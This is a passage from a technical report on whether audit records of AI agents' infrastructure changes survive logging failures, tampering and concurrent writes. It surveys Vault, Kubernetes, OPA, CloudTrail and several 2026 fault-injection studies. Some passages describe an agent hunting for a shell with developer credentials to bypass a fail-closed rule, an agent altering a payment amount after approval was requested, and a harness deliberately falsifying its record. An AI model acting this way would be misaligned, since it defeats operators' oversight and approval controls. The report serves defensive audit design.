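Operators can't add another device during such an outage, because adding one is itself a request, which Vault can't serve. HashiCorp therefore recommends enabling at least two devices in advance. But HashiCorp's *Audit devices*, an older version of the manual, warns that a device that hangs can hold up every request even when the others work.

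One of HashiCorp's sample error messages is for a failure to log the *response* to a request to issue a certificate. Vault had presumably issued the certificate by then, so the caller received an error for an operation that had taken effect. A harness that assumes nothing happened whenever Vault returns an error could be wrong, and should reconcile such cases like any other unknown outcome.

Users have also seen Vault keep handling requests when they expected it to stop. In *Vault file audit log availability behaviour*, a thread on HashiCorp's forum, a user describes tests on versions 1.18.4, 1.19.5 and 1.21.2. The user changed the audit file's owner, removed all permissions on it and finally deleted it, but Vault still read and stored secrets. After a restart, an empty audit file appeared, and the changes made in the meantime remained.

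Nobody in the thread confirmed a cause, but a likely one is how Linux handles deleted files. A program can keep writing to an open file after someone deletes it, and Linux discards the contents once the program closes the file. If that happened, every write succeeded, so nothing caused Vault to refuse requests, but the entries were lost at the restart.

Another thread, *Audit device throwing errors*, concerns versions 1.15.6 and 1.16.0. That user saw errors from the audit device while Vault kept answering requests. Neither report proves a fault in Vault, because neither user's full configuration is known. The deleted file does show that a successful write is weaker evidence that a record exists than a successful read. A harness that needs certainty should read its intent record back, preferably from a second machine.

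### Kubernetes

In Kubernetes, every request to change the cluster goes through a program called the API server, which can record each one. The server records nothing unless the operator supplies a policy file. Kubernetes' *Auditing* page defines four levels of detail that the file can specify. The table shows how they apply to an agent that changes a network rule.

| Level | What the API server records | What the retailer could learn |
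|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Nothing |
| Metadata | User, time, resource and type of request | Which rule changed, and under whose account |
| Request | The above and the body of the request | What the agent asked to change |
| RequestResponse | The above and the body of the response | What the API server sent back |

At the Metadata level, the log omits what the new rule allows, the same gap Zhao found in the AIMS minimum. No level records the state before the change. Higher levels also copy sensitive data into the log, so the sample policy in the Kubernetes documentation records changes to secrets only as metadata. The API server applies the first audit policy rule that matches a request, so a broad "None" rule near the top of the file silently overrides any later rule for the same requests.

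The operator then chooses where the events go and whether the API server waits. The server can write them to a local file or send them to a remote service, known as a webhook. Each option has three modes.

**Batch** mode buffers events and sends them later. It is the default for the remote service, and its default buffer holds 10,000 events. When the buffer is full, the API server drops new events. In an example from Kubernetes, a server handles 100 requests a second and produces two events for each. If the remote service went down, that server would fill the default buffer in about 50 seconds. The API server counts events lost to export errors, and operators should set an alarm on that count.

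**Blocking** mode, the default for a local file, holds back the response until the API server has processed the event. A request can still succeed without a record in this mode; only the strict mode prevents that. The documentation doesn't specify whether "processed" means that the event has reached the disk or only the operating system's memory.

**Blocking-strict** mode makes the whole request fail if logging fails at the RequestReceived stage, when the API server has the request but hasn't yet acted on it. This is the right moment to record intent, but the sample policy turns off logging at that stage for all requests. If an operator copied the sample and turned on blocking-strict, apparently no requests would be refused for this reason, because the API server would have no entry to write at that stage.

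Strict mode doesn't cover the event for a completed response, since by then the change has already happened.

### Open Policy Agent

When a harness queries Open Policy Agent (OPA) about whether to allow a tool call, OPA can log the query, the decision, the policy version, and a decision ID. According to OPA's *Decision Logs*, it uploads these entries periodically, and the sample settings in OPA's *Configuration* put five to ten minutes between uploads. OPA returns its decision without waiting for the upload, so the agent could have deleted volume 7 several minutes before the record of its permission left the machine.

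If an upload fails, Open Policy Agent (OPA) puts the entries back in the queue and retries with increasing delays. Its default buffer has no size limit, so a long outage could use up the machine's memory, and a crash would erase the waiting entries. If the operator sets a limit or chooses the alternative buffer, which holds 10,000 events by default, OPA drops the oldest entries when the buffer is full.

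Dropping the oldest entries has the same weakness as overwriting a full log, since a flood of harmless queries can push out the record of a harmful approval. An operator can also set OPA to drop entries above a per-second cap, which would tend to lose records when the agent was busiest.

The operator can write rules that leave some decisions out of the log. One documented example keeps only requests to delete or alter something, which suits the retailer well. Another discards every allowed request to a particular rule. With a similar setting, the retailer would log refused deletions but not permitted ones. OPA handles redaction better, because when it removes a password from an entry, it lists the removed field in the same entry, so a reader knows something is missing.

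The commercial version described in Styra's *Decision Logs Configuration* can buffer logs in memory, on disk or not at all. When the memory buffer reaches its limit, 500 MB by default, the software applies backpressure, slowing down whatever feeds it. This would also slow down a harness that waits for each decision, and therefore the agent.

### CloudTrail

CloudTrail is the most useful second source of logs that most AWS customers have, but it wasn't designed to block changes. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), which proposes a vote among several AI models before each infrastructure change, points out that by the time CloudTrail alerts anyone to a deleted backup, the data is gone. The paper's case for its proposal is stronger if existing tools look inadequate, but this criticism is correct.

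CloudTrail's delivery delay also affects reconciliation. CloudTrail typically delivers a log file about five minutes after the calls in it, but AWS doesn't guarantee that time. If the harness crashes at 02:14 and searches the delivered files at 02:15, the entry for a call made just before the crash may not have arrived yet. The harness should search again later, leaving a generous margin for late entries.

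By default, CloudTrail records management events, such as creating a server, deleting a volume or changing a permission, and keeps them searchable for 90 days. To store them longer, the customer must create a trail, which delivers log files to a storage bucket. CloudTrail records data events, which include reading, writing and deleting individual files in S3, only if the customer turns on this logging and pays for it.

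Suppose an agent deletes 40,000 backup files from a bucket and then deletes the empty bucket. CloudTrail records the bucket's deletion as a management event, but each file deletion is a data event, which it does not record by default. An investigator would see that an empty bucket was deleted and find no record of the backups. The retailer should turn on data event logging at least for its backups and for the bucket that holds the logs.

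Digest files let an auditor detect changes to logs after delivery. When validation is on for a trail, CloudTrail produces a digest every hour. Each digest lists that hour's log files and their hashes, refers to the previous digest, and is signed by AWS. CloudTrail produces a digest even when an hour has no log files, so an auditor can tell whether none were delivered or someone removed them.

The digest covers only the log files that CloudTrail delivered. If AWS failed to log an event, or the customer had not turned on logging for that type of event, the event is in neither the log file nor the digest, and validation still succeeds. Customers also have to run the validation themselves.

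### A gateway that lost records silently

PayPal operates a gateway through which its applications and more than 12,000 developers use language models. The gateway is based on Envoy, an open-source program that relays network traffic. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes its design and how it lost records. It appears to be the gateway that Shaw says lost audit records.

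In the original design, a separate control service checked each request and placed a usage event in a queue in its own memory, from which another process sent it on. This lost events without any warning in four situations:

- The queue was full.
- The sender had run out of retries.
- The server was shutting down.
- The client disconnected before the end of the response, where the usage figures arrive.

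All of these occur in normal operation, without an attacker. They are most common around overload, outages and interrupted work, which are the times investigators are most likely to ask about.

PayPal's engineers moved the record to Envoy's access log. Envoy handles every request, so it can write an entry even if the control service is down, the client disconnects or the gateway rejects the request. The control service only adds details such as the user, the application and the cost. Envoy writes each entry as a line of text on the machine's disk, and a separate program sends it to a central database. The database uses the request number to find and discard duplicates. The gateway generates this number because a client could otherwise reuse an old one and make its new request look like a duplicate.

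If Envoy crashes, it can still lose the entries from one flush interval, which is a few seconds, and if the whole machine fails, any entries not yet shipped are lost. For an agent that makes 50 calls a second, a three-second interval could mean 150 missing records. Sasidharan and colleagues accept this because the old queue put no limit on the loss and the new design does.

PayPal's gateway doesn't hold requests until they are logged. PayPal deliberately lets traffic continue when monitoring fails, but rejects requests when the access check fails. It writes each change to the gateway's own rules in the same database transaction as its audit record, so the change can't be saved without the record.

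In another fault, every request had a log entry, but the columns for details such as the user and the cost were blank. Envoy silently discards details from the control service unless its configuration lists them as permitted, and that list was missing. Counting entries would not have revealed the problem. Only a test that sent a request through a real copy of Envoy and checked the result caught it.

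The case is good evidence that a background queue can lose records unnoticed at a large, competent company. Sasidharan and colleagues give no figures for the loss, so the case doesn't show how often this happens. The queue also carried usage events for billing and analysis, which most engineers would protect less carefully than an audit log, and the gateway handles calls to models, not changes to infrastructure.

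### Commercial infrastructure agents

AWS DevOps Agent, Azure SRE Agent, Claude Code and Codex replace all or part of the retailer's harness. Their infrastructure changes still pass through the systems above, and those systems' settings apply.

Before relying on an agent product to record the prompt, the approval and the model's stated reason, the retailer has to find out whether the product records them by default, where it sends the records, and whether the agent continues when it can't deliver them. The last question is the easiest to overlook. A product that exports its records as ordinary monitoring data, for example, may follow the OpenTelemetry rule that requires a sender to drop any data the server permanently rejects.

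A short test in an account without real data would answer it better than a manual:

1. Point the product's log export at an address where nothing is listening.
2. Ask the agent to create a small volume and delete it.
3. Check whether it did so, and whether it warned anyone.
4. Restore the correct address and see whether the missing entries arrive.
5. Repeat the test with a full disk, and again while killing the agent just after it sends the command.

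If the volume is gone and the entries never arrive, the agent fails open and loses records. The retailer should repeat the test after major updates, since a new release can change the result.

Some products let the customer run a program before each tool call. The retailer could use this program to write an intent record and block the call if the write fails. This setup needs its own test, because a product might let the call proceed if the program crashes or is slow.

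If the agent runs on the vendor's servers, the retailer can't fill the disk or kill the process to test what happens when logging fails. It can ask the vendor for a written commitment on what the agent will do in that case, and regularly compare the agent's record with the cloud provider's.

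## Experiments on whether records survive failures

To find out whether software behaves as its manual describes when its log fails, someone has to break the system on purpose and count the missing records. Five single-author papers published in the second half of 2026 report measurements that bear on this question for AI agents. Each researcher tested a system they had built, so the results are evidence about designs more than about products the retailer could buy.

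Of the five studies, Shaw comes closest to addressing whether the records are complete. The other four cover topics Shaw left out, such as several programs writing to one log and what happened to the infrastructure the agent was trying to change.

### The rule and the checker

Shaw tested Oathpost, a policy decision point that follows the rule "no decision without a record". Before each tool call, a client library sends Oathpost an authorization request. Oathpost evaluates the rules, adds its decision to a hash chain in a PostgreSQL database, and waits for the database to confirm the write before it builds an answer. If any step fails, it returns an error and no decision. A client whose role is fail-closed then blocks the call, while a fail-open client runs it and leaves a gap marker.

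If the retailer's agent asked to delete volume 7, it would therefore hear "allow" only after the record of that permission was safe. Shaw breaks the promise down into five properties:

1. Every decision that a client received appears in the log exactly once, with the same outcome.
2. No request has more than one decision record.
3. Every decision record belongs to a request that a client really sent.
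4. The hash chain verifies, and its numbering has no gaps.
5. Clients obey their failure setting. A fail-closed role runs a call only after a recorded "allow", and every call that a fail-open role runs leaves a decision record or a gap marker.

Nobody can check the first, third and fifth from the log alone, because it doesn't show what clients sent, what answers they received, or which calls they ran. Shaw therefore had the clients keep their own records. Each simulated request carried a unique number, which Oathpost copied into its log, and the program sending the requests saved every answer it received. After a run, a script killed Oathpost so that it couldn't add late records, then compared the clients' records with the log, number by number.

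### Thirteen faults

Shaw broke one component at a time. Seven of the 13 faults affected the database or the connection to it: an orderly stop, a crash, a freeze, two kinds of network cut and two degrees of slowness. The other six were filling the storage for the records, killing Oathpost itself, killing or freezing the rules engine, and killing or freezing Redis, an in-memory store that holds call counters. Each run lasted 75 seconds at 30 requests a second, with most faults active from second 20 to second 40. Shaw ran each fault five times and did five runs with no fault, for a total of 70 runs and 155,946 requests.

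The table shows selected results. Each row combines five runs, for a total of 11,139 requests. "Late" means the decision arrived more than two seconds after the request, when the client library would already have timed out.

| Fault | Decisions received | Refused | No answer | No answer, yet recorded | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11,139 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Database killed | 8,335 | 2,804 | 0 | 0 | 221 |
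| Network cut, then restored | 8,517 | 2,573 | 49 | 45 | 177 |
| Database slowed by 50 ms each way | 8,609 | 2,321 | 209 | 149 | 316 |
| Record storage full | 9,303 | 1,836 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Oathpost killed three times | 9,555 | 352 | 1,232 | 4 | 833 |
| Rules engine killed | 8,304 | 2,835 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Redis killed | 9,494 | 1,645 | 0 | 0 | 1,092 |

Across all 70 runs, clients received 125,112 decisions, and the checker found each one in the log exactly once, with the right outcome. It found no request with two records and no record without a request. All 70 chains passed verification, including by a separate program that had no access to the database.

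The full-disk runs are the nearest match to the retailer's problem. Oathpost kept answering requests for a few seconds, until it used up the last 512 KB, and then refused them all. When the script freed the space, service resumed within a second without a restart. This fault stopped only the table of records from growing. The database's recovery log was on another disk, and Shaw didn't test what happens when that disk fills up.

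A slow database was nearly as disruptive as a crashed one. With a 50-millisecond delay added in each direction, only about 12% of the requests sent during the fault got a decision, compared with about 8% when the database had crashed. An operator who monitors only whether the log is running could miss this problem.

None of the 125,112 decisions in the experiment was missing. Shaw rejects the naive calculation that would put the failure rate below about one in 40,000, because nearly all the danger lies in the fraction of a second around the moment of failure. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how many such moments the experiment produced, which was five for most faults.

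### Seven decisions that disappeared

Because a checker that never finds anything might be broken, Shaw deliberately weakened the system with a database setting called asynchronous commit. Normally PostgreSQL confirms a write only after forcing the entry in its recovery log to disk. With asynchronous commit, it confirms the write first and forces the entry to disk shortly afterwards, so a crash in between loses confirmed writes. PostgreSQL's documentation, which Shaw quotes, warns against the setting when a client will take outside action on the assumption that the transaction will be preserved. This warning applies to an agent that waits for permission before deleting a volume.

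Shaw repeated the database crash five times with this setting. The crashes erased seven decisions that clients had already received, including at least one in every run. All seven had arrived within a tenth of a second of the crash. Five crashes with the normal setting erased no decisions.

Every damaged chain still verified, as it would after a truncation attack. *CATP* (2026), which describes another prototype for agent audit evidence, reports a similar result for deliberate cuts. In its test, a log of 600 entries passed its own check after being cut to 550 entries and after being cut to 350. A checkpoint taken at entry 400 and stored elsewhere exposed only the cut to 350.

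The control also shows that writing the record before answering isn't enough. Oathpost did this in these runs too, but the meaning of the database's "confirmed" had changed. An administrator can change that meaning with one line of configuration, perhaps while trying to make the system faster.

### Why a recorded permission doesn't prove execution

The faults did leave some decisions in the log that never reached the client. This happened with 287 of the 1,668 requests that never got an answer. Most came from the slow database, where Oathpost finished its work after the client had stopped waiting. In one further case, Oathpost reported to a client that it couldn't record the decision, although the database had saved it just before crashing.

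Late answers were far more common. There were 4,548 of them, or 3.6% of all decisions, and nearly half came from the Redis faults.

Suppose the retailer's harness requests permission to delete volume 7 at 02:14:07, and the database stalls. At 02:14:09 the harness times out and leaves the volume in place. At 02:14:12 the database recovers and Oathpost records "allow". If an engineer then deletes the volume by hand at 03:00, the decision log will show that the agent had permission to delete a volume that is now missing. Someone who takes "allow" to mean that the agent deleted the volume will wrongly blame it.

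Shaw considers this the safe way for the log to be wrong, since it has an extra record but every action is still recorded. This is safe as long as readers know that the log can contain extra records. To find out whether a call ran, they need the harness's own log or, for infrastructure, the control plane's log.

A second experiment tracked calls through to the tool. Eight threads made 17,810 calls through the real client library while Shaw killed the database, Oathpost or Redis, or left everything running. No fail-closed call ran without a recorded "allow", and 364 fail-closed calls were refused during the outages. Every fail-open call that ran left a decision record or a gap marker.

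Sixty-five fail-open calls left both a decision record and a gap marker, the double recording mentioned earlier. All of them happened during the Redis crash, when Oathpost took more than two seconds to decide. Clients made 1,989 fail-open calls under that fault, but adding the decision records to the gap markers would give 2,054, because it counts those 65 calls twice.

Shaw proposes two repairs. The client could send its deadline with the request, so that Oathpost rejects it after that time, and a gap marker could name the decision that the client gave up on. Neither repair was in the version tested.

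Reading the code also revealed a weakness. If the database saves a decision but Oathpost reports a failure, a client that retries gets a new evaluation and a second record. The main runs could not have shown this because the program that sent the 155,946 requests never retried any of them, so the result for the second property is weaker than it looks.

When Redis was down, Oathpost could not read its counters, so it couldn't apply rules such as rate limits. It still answered for fail-open roles, but marked those rules as "not evaluated" in the record. This is worth copying because it lets a reader see which checks did not run, whereas a plain "allow" would have implied that the call passed them all.

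### What it costs to record first

At 20 decisions a second, Oathpost took an average of 28.6 milliseconds per decision, including 12.9 milliseconds (about 45%) to write the record. With 99% of answers arriving within half a second, one customer could get a median of 58.5 decisions a second over five repetitions, with a range of 19.4 to 63.9.

The limit comes from the hash chain. Each record needs the fingerprint of the one before, so Oathpost locks the end of a customer's chain while it adds a record, and all other requests from that customer wait. Shaw estimates that each write holds the lock for about 13 milliseconds. Forcing the data to disk takes only about 2.5 milliseconds, and four exchanges with the database take about 4.5. Most of the remaining 6 are probably spent preparing and hashing the record.

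On this machine, asynchronous commit would have been a very poor choice. It raised the median from 58.5 to 59.6 decisions a second, a difference well within the noise, and it lost records in every crash.

The distance to the database affects the delay much more than the disk does, because all four exchanges happen while the lock is held. A database in another building adds a few milliseconds to each exchange.

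| Delay added to each exchange | Rate for one customer, per second | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77 | Measured, writing records only |
| 3 ms | About 40 | Calculated from the lock time |
| 100 ms | 1.09 | Measured in the full system |
| 500 ms | 0.12 | Measured in the full system |

Each customer has a separate chain, so customers don't wait for each other. Four customers together completed about three times as many decisions as one. A large company could give each team its own chain. Shaw also suggests doing the locked work in a single exchange, or letting several records share one disk write, but didn't measure either change.

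The retailer's 2,000 changes a year would use very little of one chain's capacity, but an agent that makes 50 calls a second would use nearly all of it if every call, including read-only calls, needed a recorded decision.

Beshane measured a simpler arrangement, a log kept in local files on an Apple computer. With four threads, the prototype handled about 27,193 requests a second when it left records in the operating system's memory, and about 242 when it forced each one to disk. The median wait rose from 0.14 to 16 milliseconds. Extra threads didn't help because they all queued for one lock, and the wait rose from about 4 milliseconds with one thread to 32 with eight.

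The disk writes took similar times in both experiments, roughly 4 milliseconds in Beshane's and 2.5 in Shaw's. They account for most of the overhead in Beshane's but only a small part in Shaw's, because Shaw's system does much more around each write. In both, making a record durable takes milliseconds, usually less time than a cloud command takes to delete a volume.

Beshane's signed receipts also address the problem that asynchronous commit creates. In Shaw's weakened system, a client got the same "allow" whether or not its record was safe. A receipt would have shown whether it was, and one marked "durable" would let the client challenge an operator who later couldn't produce the record. The mark is still only as trustworthy as the storage beneath it. Arslan acknowledges that some of the speed measurements for Janus, the proxy that holds an action until its record is durable, were made on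 a virtual disk that may confirm a write it hasn't completed.

Janus already lets concurrent records share a disk write, as Shaw recommends, but high load still slowed it. Its full decision path added a median of 5.4 milliseconds per step with one request at a time, 13.5 with eight at once and 2,000 earlier tasks in the log, and 66 with 256 at once. Arslan traced most of the delay at high load to updating a database view of the log before each decision.

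### How far Shaw's results reach

All parts of the experiment ran on one Windows laptop, which Shaw kept using for other work. The counts of missing records shouldn't depend much on the machine, but the speeds and the numbers of late answers do.

The faults were also benign, stopping or slowing one program at a time. Nobody cut the power, damaged a disk or tampered with the log. A dishonest administrator could have tampered with the newest records, because at times several hundred of them were not yet covered by a signed checkpoint. Only three faults tested the client library's behaviour, and none crashed the client while it was writing a gap marker.

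Shaw wrote both Oathpost and the checker. The weakened system shows that the checker can detect a missing decision, but Shaw ran no such test for duplicate records, records without a request or broken chains. Other people can recount the results from the published data, but they can't recompute the hashes because the archive leaves out the chains.

The most practical limit is that Oathpost fails open by default, even for roles whose policy it is supposed to enforce. If a retailer installed it and changed nothing, its agent would delete volumes during an outage and leave gap markers. The result for fail-closed roles applies only after somebody changes that setting, as with most of the infrastructure software described earlier.

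### Records lost with nothing broken

The lock that slows Oathpost down also prevents simultaneous writes from losing or damaging records, which can happen without a crash. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) tested a system that checks an agent's commands and appends every decision, execution and result to a shared text file. The log was complete when actions ran one after another. When several writers added to the file at once, 9.66% of records were lost with two writers, 21.93% with four and 31.32% with eight. Twelve lines were also torn, meaning damaged partway through.

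No component had failed, and the writers got no warning. The reading software also hid the damage by skipping any line it couldn't parse. Jing added a separate health check to count those lines, but it can't count records that left no line.

The fix locked the file, wrote each record in a single operation and forced it to disk. Losses then fell to zero in all five repetitions with each of one, two, four and eight writers, but writes took about 4.5 times as long.

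A retailer could easily recreate the original fault by running three copies of the storage agent that append to one file on a shared machine. A test with one agent would never reveal it. The percentages come from one Windows computer and may not apply to other systems.

The other designs avoid this by allowing only one writer at a time, so writes have to queue. Oathpost locks the end of the chain. Beshane's prototype stops a second process from opening the log directory for writing, and Janus gives each log a single writer. *L3M* (2026) describes a harness for agents that extend themselves, which uses a component called the sequencer to do the same.

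### Durable on one machine

To test Janus, Arslan killed the component that coordinates tasks at every step of a series of scenarios, 225 times in all. Each task resumed and reached the same result as an uninterrupted one. Arslan also killed the program that writes the log 81,033 times over 72 hours and found no damage to the log's integrity.

A much smaller test had a worse result. Arslan killed the main copy of the log while it was receiving records and switched to a second copy. The second copy accepted its first new record after 185 milliseconds, but it was missing one in 40 of the writes that Janus had already confirmed. The log still passed verification despite the gap. Presumably the missing record had been saved on the first copy but hadn't yet reached the second.

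This is the same failure as in Shaw's weakened system, but it happens when the machine is lost instead of when the program crashes. A record that survives a crash of the program can still be lost with the machine. The retailer might want confirmation from both copies before an irreversible deletion, but as calculated earlier, this prevents changes whenever either copy is down.

Arslan also found a fault that left every record in place but made the log misleading. Janus tied a person's approval to an attempt at a step, not to the details of that attempt. An agent could ask for approval of a payment of 100, change the amount to 1,000,000 while the person was deciding, and the approval would still count. Janus also kept the original proposal only in memory, so if it restarted before the person answered, the approval applied to whatever the agent proposed next.

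The audit tool accepted this history as correct because it checked each decision against the facts recorded with it, and each was consistent on its own. Arslan's first repair missed five other routes to the same result. The system had passed all its own checks, yet the flaw would have let an engineer's approval for volume 9 cover the deletion of volume 7.

### Asking the target what happened

Shaw's checker has information about what clients were told and, in the second experiment, whether the tool ran, but not about what the tool changed. Xu put the checker in a simulated service that kept a list of every change it received. The harness, which Xu calls a runtime, added alerts, updated tickets and moved cases between states while Xu injected ten kinds of fault. Xu collected the proposals from two language models beforehand so that every version of the runtime received the same ones.

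The three simpler versions repeated a change in 117 of 200 trials with a crash or a replayed request, while the full version repeated none. The full version recorded each action before sending it and gave each action a stable identifier that the service recognised. After a failure, it queried the service to find out what had happened.

In later trials, where the service's reply was lost or arrived late, the simpler versions duplicated every alert and every ticket update. They never duplicated a change of case state, because the service checked the current state first and rejected the second attempt. Infrastructure commands differ in a similar way. Repeating a request to create a server can create a second server, while repeating a request to delete volume 7 has no effect because the volume is already gone.

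Xu then removed the parts that record an action before and after it runs. In all 170 relevant trials, the service had made a change for which the runtime had no final record. This never happened with those parts in place. Removing them also reduced successful recoveries from 300 to 200 out of 300. Because Xu removed several parts together, the experiment can't show which mattered most.

The full version saved its detailed evidence only after acting, so the failures that left 75 actions unresolved, as mentioned earlier, came too late to stop any change. Oathpost writes before it answers, so its failed writes led to refusals. *L3M* has the same gap between an effect and the record of its result.

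On Linux, keeping durable records and recovering from failures reduced throughput, while checking permission and refusing unauthorized actions had no measurable effect. The version with no safeguards completed 318.8 operations a second, and the version that rejected unauthorized actions completed 319.2. Durable authorization and logging lowered the rate to 163.2, and the full version completed 41.9.

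Xu ran 7,513 trials on each of two operating systems, but the trials reused 24 invented cases, and the service was a small database on the same machine. The experimental code and full data are not public.

### What nobody has tested

None of these experiments changed real cloud infrastructure. Shaw's tool recorded only that it had run, Xu's service was simulated, and Arslan's trial with a live model used invented loan applications. *OpenKedge* (2026) is designed for cloud commands such as shutting down servers, and it allows a change to run only if the change produces a verifiable chain of evidence. That rule still needs to be fault-tested, as Shaw did with Oathpost, against a provider whose own log can arrive minutes late.

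Whether these results hold at scale is just as uncertain. The fault tests ran on single machines, and most lasted minutes. A large company might have hundreds of agents in several regions, with a log, a login service and a control plane that share a network and fail together. Shaw broke only one component at a time, so we can infer little from those tests about what happens when several fail at once.

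The experiments also didn't test how a live model would act while its log was failing, because Shaw's calls came from a script and Xu's from saved responses. A real agent that receives an error might wait, retry many times, or look for a shell with the developer's credentials. Using that shell would bypass a fail-closed rule without breaking any of the five properties.

Shaw argues against a design in which the system answers first and writes the record in the background, but measured only a database that confirms too early. A background queue probably loses more records, as PayPal's did, though nobody has counted the losses from both designs under the same faults.

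The retailer could close part of this gap itself. It could have a live agent create and delete disposable volumes in a test account for a few hours while a script interrupts the log, the network and the harness. It would then compare the calls the harness made, the records in the log, and the changes in the cloud provider's own log. Shaw's method would expose permissions that went missing, and Xu's would expose changes that no finished record explains. Before trusting a comparison that shows no discrepancies, the retailer should delete a few records by hand and check that it detects the deletions.

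## Whether an outsider can tell that something is missing

Shaw could count missing decisions because the simulated clients kept their own list of the answers they received. An outsider usually has no such list. A customer whose orders were in the lost database, or the retailer's insurer, reads whatever log the retailer hands over after the event. Zhao proves that if the retailer wrote the whole log, the outsider can never establish that it is complete.

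### Turning a promise into a claim someone can check

Suppose the retailer now tells its customers that a person approves every deletion. Nobody can check that sentence as it stands. Zhao would first have the retailer name the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle the matter (with their writers), and the rule for reaching a verdict. The parties agree on all of this before anyone opens a log, so that nobody can pick a convenient definition afterwards. The retailer's claim might become:

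- **Policy:** storage rules, version 13, under which an engineer must approve each deletion in advance and the approval must name the volume
- **Actions and period:** every volume the agent deleted in March
- **Records:** the harness's log, the approval log kept by the policy decision point, and the cloud provider's log
- **Decision rule:** one of three verdicts

The claim that the agent had a valid approval for every volume it deleted is *contradicted* if the records show that it deleted a volume without one. To show that an approval is missing, the auditor needs an approval log that is complete for the period in which an engineer could have approved the deletion. The claim is *supported* if there is evidence that the records include every deletion and that each one was approved. Otherwise it is *undecidable*, and the auditor names the record that would have settled it.

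### Two histories with the same log

Zhao's model has two kinds of writer. The audited party (the agent and the team that runs it) writes its own records and may leave out an action, but never records one it didn't take. An independent writer accurately records whatever passes through it, and the audited party can't alter those records. A decision rule is sound if it never supports a false claim and never contradicts a true one.

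Now take two possible versions of March:

| | History A | History B |
|---|---|---|
| Volumes the agent deleted | 3 and 9 | 3, 7 and 9 |
| Volumes an engineer approved | 3 and 9 | 3 and 9 |
| Deletions in the harness's log | 3 and 9 | 3 and 9 |
| The retailer's claim | True | False |

An auditor who has only the harness's log sees the same entries in history A and history B, so any rule must give the same verdict in both. Because "supported" would be wrong in history B and "contradicted" would be wrong in history A, the only sound verdict is "undecidable".

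The argument doesn't depend on volume 7 or on March. If someone could add a violating action to the history without changing any independent record the auditor reads, then no sound rule can ever support the claim. A hash chain doesn't help, because the harness calculates it over the entries it wrote, and it never wrote one for volume 7. The chain, its signatures and even a witness's checkpoint are identical in the two histories, so a more experienced auditor couldn't tell the histories apart either.

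The provider's log distinguishes the two histories because it shows two deletions in history A and three in history B. If the third entry identifies the agent and a complete approval log has no entry for volume 7, the two logs together contradict the claim.

### Why refuting a claim is easier than supporting it

That one deletion is enough to refute the claim, even if many other entries are lost. Supporting the claim requires evidence about every deletion in March, including any the harness didn't record. The retailer could match 400 deletions to 400 approvals and still get "undecidable" if an hour of the provider's log was missing and no other record covered that hour.

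Financial auditing standards distinguish completeness (every event was recorded) from occurrence (the recorded events happened). Auditors test completeness by starting from an outside source, such as a bank confirmation, and tracing it into the company's books. An agent's log has no such source by default.

Even an extra entry in an independent log may not settle whether the agent's log is incomplete. In an example from Zhao, a mail gateway's log lists four emails from the agent's account, while the agent's signed log lists three and passes verification. The agent may have sent the fourth by an unlogged route, its log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the account. Zhao classes the fourth email as undecidable because the agent and staff share the account. The retailer would have the same problem with volume 7 if its agent and storage team used the same role, which is another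 reason to issue a fresh credential for each run.

The proof gives only necessary conditions. An independent log makes support possible, but the retailer must still show that every relevant deletion had to pass through it.

### How well the assumptions hold

The assumption that the audited party never invents an action is doubtful. A faulty harness could log a deletion that it never sent, and a dishonest retailer could add an entry that blames the agent for an engineer's mistake. Without the assumption, more histories fit the same entries in the harness's log, so support remains impossible. Refutation also becomes harder, because the harness's entry no longer establishes that the agent deleted volume 7. The auditor would need the provider's log to show both the deletion and who made it.

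A second writer's records can be inaccurate too. CloudTrail's entries can be late or missing, and it records some kinds of deletion only if the customer pays for the extra logging. If the provider and the harness both missed volume 7, the auditor would support a false claim. If the approval log had lost an entry, the auditor would wrongly accuse the retailer of a violation. An honest auditor would therefore state the condition in the verdict, for example "supported, provided that the provider's log is complete for March".

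Whether a log is independent also depends on who is checking it. Zhao counts an authorization server run by another team as an independent writer. That seems reasonable for the retailer's internal auditor, but a customer might regard the whole retailer as the audited party. The approval log would then be the retailer's record of itself. The provider's log would still be independent, but it holds no approvals, and Zhao proves that a claim about approvals can't be supported if only the audited party records them.

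The retailer could send a checkpoint of its approval log to a witness before each deletion. That would prove that the approval record existed before the deletion, though not that a person had given the approval. Satisfying a very suspicious customer would require someone outside the retailer to run the approval service.

### What readers notice in a false log

Investigators can make guesses that a sound rule does not allow, and an omission might leave clues such as an abrupt change of subject. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much readers notice. The researchers ran five existing harnesses on fourteen programming tasks, of which eight reproduced failures from production incidents and six came from a standard set of software repairs. Each harness attempted every task twice, for at most seven minutes, with Claude Sonnet 5. The researchers repeated all of these runs with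 DeepSeek V4 and the runs for three of the harnesses with GPT-5.5, for 364 runs in total.

They also examined the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including these five, and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that ran the agent. Three keep an append-only log, but the same software writes it, and the other thirteen don't keep even that. A language model made these judgements, and a model from another company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen. No person checked this finding. People checked a sample of the study's other findings about the frameworks, but agreed slightly less often than the researchers had required, so the paper makes no claims based on those other findings.

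To test whether a hash chain would expose a false record, Dai and colleagues modified one harness, aider, to falsify its record during the run. In 14 runs it left out one of the model's replies, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

Another harness, SWE-agent, lost content without any tampering. It accepts only one tool call per reply. If the model sends more, SWE-agent rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call, but it saves neither the reply nor the rejection in its record. For this or a similar reason, the records of 19 of its 28 GPT-5.5 runs lacked tool calls that the model had made. Those calls never ran, so the same fault in the retailer's harness would hide attempted deletions but not completed ones.

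Dai and colleagues then gave readers 115 original records and 115 copies, each altered in one place. Some copies lacked a passage, some had an invented one, and others had a changed detail, such as a failed test reported as passed. The researchers refined the alterations until a strong model comparing both versions side by side could identify the altered one no better than chance.

| Reader | Altered copies flagged | Clean originals flagged |
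|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations, but only by also flagging two in five unaltered logs. Claude's figures look the most useful, but because altered logs are probably rare, most of the logs it flagged would probably be clean. If one log in a hundred had been altered, about ten of every eleven that Claude flagged would be clean.

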